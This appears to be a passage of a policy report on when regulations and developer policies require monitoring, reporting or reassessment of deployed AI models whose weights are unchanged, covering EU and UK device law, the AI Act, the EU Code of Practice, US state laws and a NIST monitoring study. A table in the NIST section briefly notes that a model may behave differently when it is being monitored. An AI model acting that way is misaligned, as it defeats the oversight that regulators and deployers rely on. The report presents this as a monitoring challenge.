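The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have a plan for actively collecting and analysing data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use, without waiting for reports of harm. Its definition of an incident includes a deterioration in performance, even if the manufacturer has changed nothing, so a frozen model that gets worse can be a legal problem.

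The manufacturer must report most serious incidents within 15 days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health within 10 days, and a serious threat to public health within two days. It must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. These trend reports have no fixed deadline.

Trend reporting is the existing duty that best fits gradual decline. One unnecessary recall after breast screening is unlikely to count as a serious incident, but a threefold rise in such recalls could be a reportable trend. The manufacturer sets the expected rate, the method and the period of observation in advance, and these choices affect whether it detects a rise. For example, a manufacturer that averages results over all its customers might miss a jump at one hospital.

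Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must also summarise their findings every year, or every two years for some medium-risk devices. These reports are too infrequent to catch a change like Grampian's promptly, so early detection depends on the monitoring between them.

Great Britain introduced similar rules on June 16, 2025. Manufacturers there must also have surveillance plans, report significant trends and meet the same deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

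Both sets of rules depend on manufacturers getting data from hospitals. The EU regulation requires governments to encourage hospitals to report problems but does not oblige hospitals to do so, though national laws may. The duties also apply to each manufacturer's own product, so the maker of an X-ray machine has to monitor that machine, but no provision specifically requires it to warn the maker of a separate AI product before upgrading the machine's software. The maker of the AI product must make sure the product works with the equipment it is meant for, which is hard without knowing when that equipment will change.

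### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes similar duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and software that employers use to select staff. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of these data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system.

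A hospital that deploys the system must monitor it according to its instructions. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty could cover missing laboratory results or a new data feed, even if the provider never learns about them. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

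A provider must also repeat the system's conformity assessment, the check it passed before sale, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change to the system after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A new tool, threshold or system prompt could qualify without any retraining if it had one of these effects. A new disease would not qualify, because it does not change the system, so the provider would have to detect its effects through monitoring. An upgrade to another company's X-ray machine probably wouldn't qualify either.

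An organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Suppose a company sells hospitals a high-risk diagnostic chatbot intended only for doctors, and one hospital group opens it to the public. The group has changed the intended purpose, so it could become responsible for a new assessment even though it has never had access to the weights.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. On either timetable, the duties don't yet cover AI in medical devices.

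### When the EU Code requires a new model report

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping people to build weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. These systemic-risk rules cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (CSET, 2025). Regulators will presume that providers who follow a voluntary Code of Practice comply with the Act.

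The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code is the most specific official text on what to do when the weights stay the same. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must give the EU's AI Office a report justifying why the systemic risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The code gives five examples of such grounds, and each can arise without retraining. In the right-hand column, only the illustrations of new tools and more computing power come from the code.

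| Ground for an update | How it could arise with frozen weights |
|---|---|
| A condition the company named in advance has come true | The company named a certain success rate on dangerous tasks, and users reach it with a new scaffold |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially | The company adds tools or lets the model use more computing power for each answer |
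| Its use or its integration into other systems has changed materially | A service for specialists opens to the public |
| A serious incident or near miss has occurred | Someone uses the model, or a similar one, in a cyberattack |
| New developments cast serious doubt on the earlier tests | Researchers find a much better way to test for a dangerous ability |

New tools, more computing power at the time of use and new integrations therefore count, but only if the change is material. The last ground also covers the possibility that an old capability test used a poor scaffold. If a new scaffold raised GPT-5.4's success rate on dangerous tasks as much as one did on CORE-Bench, its developer could hardly rely on the old result.

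The deadline depends on whether the company caused the change. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. The code's glossary treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of one model, so adding a powerful tool appears to fall under this rule. If the change has another cause, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it to finish both. It must then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, though it can delay by up to 15 business days if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim version.

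A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. The exemption doesn't mention changes in use, so a company whose users had changed a great deal could avoid the scheduled update. It would still have to update the report if the new use materially undermined the report's justification.

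Between full assessments, companies must run lighter tests at points they choose in advance. The code suggests basing these points on time, user access, computing power or the model's means of acting. Companies must also monitor models after release, including in their own products. Anthropic, for example, would have to monitor Claude within Claude Code as well as on its own.

The code would still not have covered much of what went wrong with Claude Code. A model that writes slightly worse programs does not pose a systemic risk, and lower reasoning effort probably makes it less dangerous. It is less clear whether the code would have covered Grok's antisemitic posts. The code includes hateful content among the risks companies should consider, but a risk is systemic only if it comes from the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The Commission published the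 code on July 10, 2025, two days after the posts, and xAI later signed its safety chapter.

These duties largely do not apply to hosts of open-weight models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A host can break a chat template or compress the weights with a tiny fraction of that.

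The deadline is shorter if a model contributes to serious harm. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The final report must analyse the cause, including the inputs and any failed safeguards, so confirming that the weights were unchanged is not enough.

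CSET criticises the code for requiring companies to publish summaries only in limited circumstances. A customer may therefore not know that a new tool led to a reassessment, or that the developer decided none was needed.

### Developers' own policies and US state laws

The leading developers' published policies on catastrophic risks also contain triggers other than a new model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to the EU code. Its April 2025 version covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or adding major features, if the company's earlier reports on abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. It also covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do.

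Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on elapsed time. Version 3, from February 2026, commits the company to a new risk report every three to six months. The 2025 version required a full reassessment after six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. This would have covered better prompts and scaffolds, even if each one made little difference.

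The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It puts less emphasis on changes in use than OpenAI's framework does.

In all three policies the company itself judges whether a change is significant, and none is meant to catch everyday declines in quality.

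California's law on frontier models, SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain publicly how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a report. Giving a model a new tool could therefore require a report at one company but not at another. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

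New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Both laws focus on catastrophic harm, so neither would require a developer to report a moderate fall in accuracy after a change in who uses the model.

### Six kinds of monitoring and the gaps NIST found

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4 by the US government's standards institute, examines why monitoring is difficult. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in spring 2025 with more than 250 participants. The report imposes no duties. It divides monitoring into six categories and records the problems that experts raised in each.

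| Category | What it checks | A problem that experts raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers for comparison arrive late, cost too much or don't exist |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Logs are spread over many computers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Few studies examine how each changes the other |
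| Security | Attacks and misuse | A model may behave differently when it is being monitored |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and policies | Rules vary between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | A harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any one report |

A hospital that monitored only functionality could miss an operational problem, such as a fault in a data feed, or a human factor, such as doctors who had stopped responding to alerts. Human factors came up more among workshop participants than in the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that this area is underexplored. The counts depend on who attended and which papers the researchers chose, so they can't show which kind of failure is most common.

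Other problems affected every category. Organisations lack trusted standards for monitoring methods and a mature system for sharing information about incidents. Participants did not agree on who should monitor, who should fix problems or what should trigger a new evaluation, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The FDA put largely the same questions to the public in 2025, which suggests that regulators can't simply write an existing standard into law.

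Hospital research has a similar gap. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) found that few papers on prediction models in routine use described continuing monitoring. The review is selective, and hospitals may monitor models without publishing about it.

### Developers, deployers and equipment suppliers

European device law and the AI Act place the main duty on the company that sells the AI product. That company knows how the model should behave, can compare many customers, and is usually the only one that can change the weights. But it may not know that a hospital has moved to a new laboratory system or that nurses are ignoring alerts. Rao and colleagues report that developers, hosts and application providers each have only part of the information.

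The deployer sees more of these changes and can usually act fastest. Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts without waiting for Epic. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker has urged buyers of AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. If a hospital waits until something goes wrong, it may find that nobody thinks they are responsible for that decision.

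Equipment suppliers and model hosts are often the first to know about a change, because they make it. But the rules described here give them few specific duties towards the people who run someone else's model. A hospital can try to add such duties by contract, for example by requiring notice before a scanner upgrade. A small customer of a large cloud company may have to accept standard terms, so contracts are less help to it.

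### The case against heavier duties

Monitoring requires money and skilled staff, and small hospitals have little of either. Most of the deployments that Amusa and colleagues found were at large academic hospitals in rich countries. Small hospitals also have too few cases to detect a modest fall in accuracy within a useful time, so requiring them to look for one would achieve little. This is a good reason not to give every hospital the same task, but it does not apply to counting alerts, which costs little, or to manufacturers, which can pool results from many hospitals to find a decline that affects them all.

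Routine testing would also produce false alarms. If manufacturers tested each of 1,600 devices once a week at 5% significance and reported every positive result, the regulator would receive about 4,160 false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. Stricter significance thresholds would reduce that number, as would requiring manufacturers to investigate alarms and report only important ones. EU device law takes the second approach by limiting trend reports to changes that matter for the balance of benefits and risks. However, the manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a change is important, and it has an interest in finding that it is not.

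A duty to stop using a model during retesting could also harm patients. Amusa and colleagues cite a San Diego hospital where deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after it introduced a sepsis model, or about 22 fewer deaths in five months. If the model caused the whole improvement, suspending it would lead to about four more deaths a month. The study compared periods before and after the introduction, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. A rule could avoid much of this harm by allowing use to continue during the retest unless there is evidence of serious danger.

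The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. It adds that the framework could be wrong "in either direction", and that rules that let failing products stay in use could also reduce demand for good ones.

Protecting privacy limits what anyone can monitor, because conversation logs and medical records contain personal information. Rao and colleagues note that even timestamps and descriptions of activity can help identify a user. Privacy limits also slowed Anthropic's search for its infrastructure faults in 2025. Some checks avoid this problem. Fixed test prompts involve no users, and a manufacturer can learn a lot from a hospital's daily totals. These methods don't show what new users are asking, however, so a regulator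 that wants to detect changes in use must either accept some access to real data or miss some changes.

Developers also object that they can't monitor deployments they have no access to. This objection is most convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can run privately and which a developer can't recall, so a duty to track every copy would be impossible to meet. It is weaker for a company that hosts its own model, since the company controls the serving software and can measure how its products behave. For software that runs inside a hospital, monitoring depends on whether the hospital shares its data. The AI Act requires deployers to inform providers of risks, but that requirement does not yet cover medical devices.

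Strict reporting rules may discourage monitoring, because an organisation that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. Rao and colleagues report that participants worried companies lack incentives to disclose incidents. To reduce the fear of reporting, the EU code states that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. European device law goes further and makes monitoring itself compulsory, so a manufacturer can't avoid its duties by not collecting data.

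### Triggers at a glance

The table covers cases in which nobody has retrained the model.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules on changes | A change to the device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Manufacturer | Before the change, unless an approved plan covers it | In force |
| FDA adverse event reports | Death, serious injury or, for manufacturers, a dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer and hospital | 30 days or 5 working days for manufacturers; 10 working days for hospitals | In force |
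| EU and British device rules | Serious incident | Manufacturer | 2, 10 or 15 days | In force |
| EU and British device rules | Significant rise in lesser incidents | Manufacturer | No fixed number of days | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Substantial modification | Provider, or whoever makes the change | Before the modified system goes into use | Not yet in force for medical devices |
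| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reason to suspect a risk | Deployer | Without undue delay | Not yet in force for medical devices |
| EU Code of Practice | Material change in tools, computing power, use or integrations | Companies that signed | Before release if deliberate, otherwise a reasonable time | In force, voluntary |
| OpenAI's framework | Significant change in deployment that makes earlier reports inapplicable | OpenAI | Set by the company | Company policy |
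| California's SB 53 | "Substantially modified" frontier model | Developer | By the time of release | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | Large developer | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
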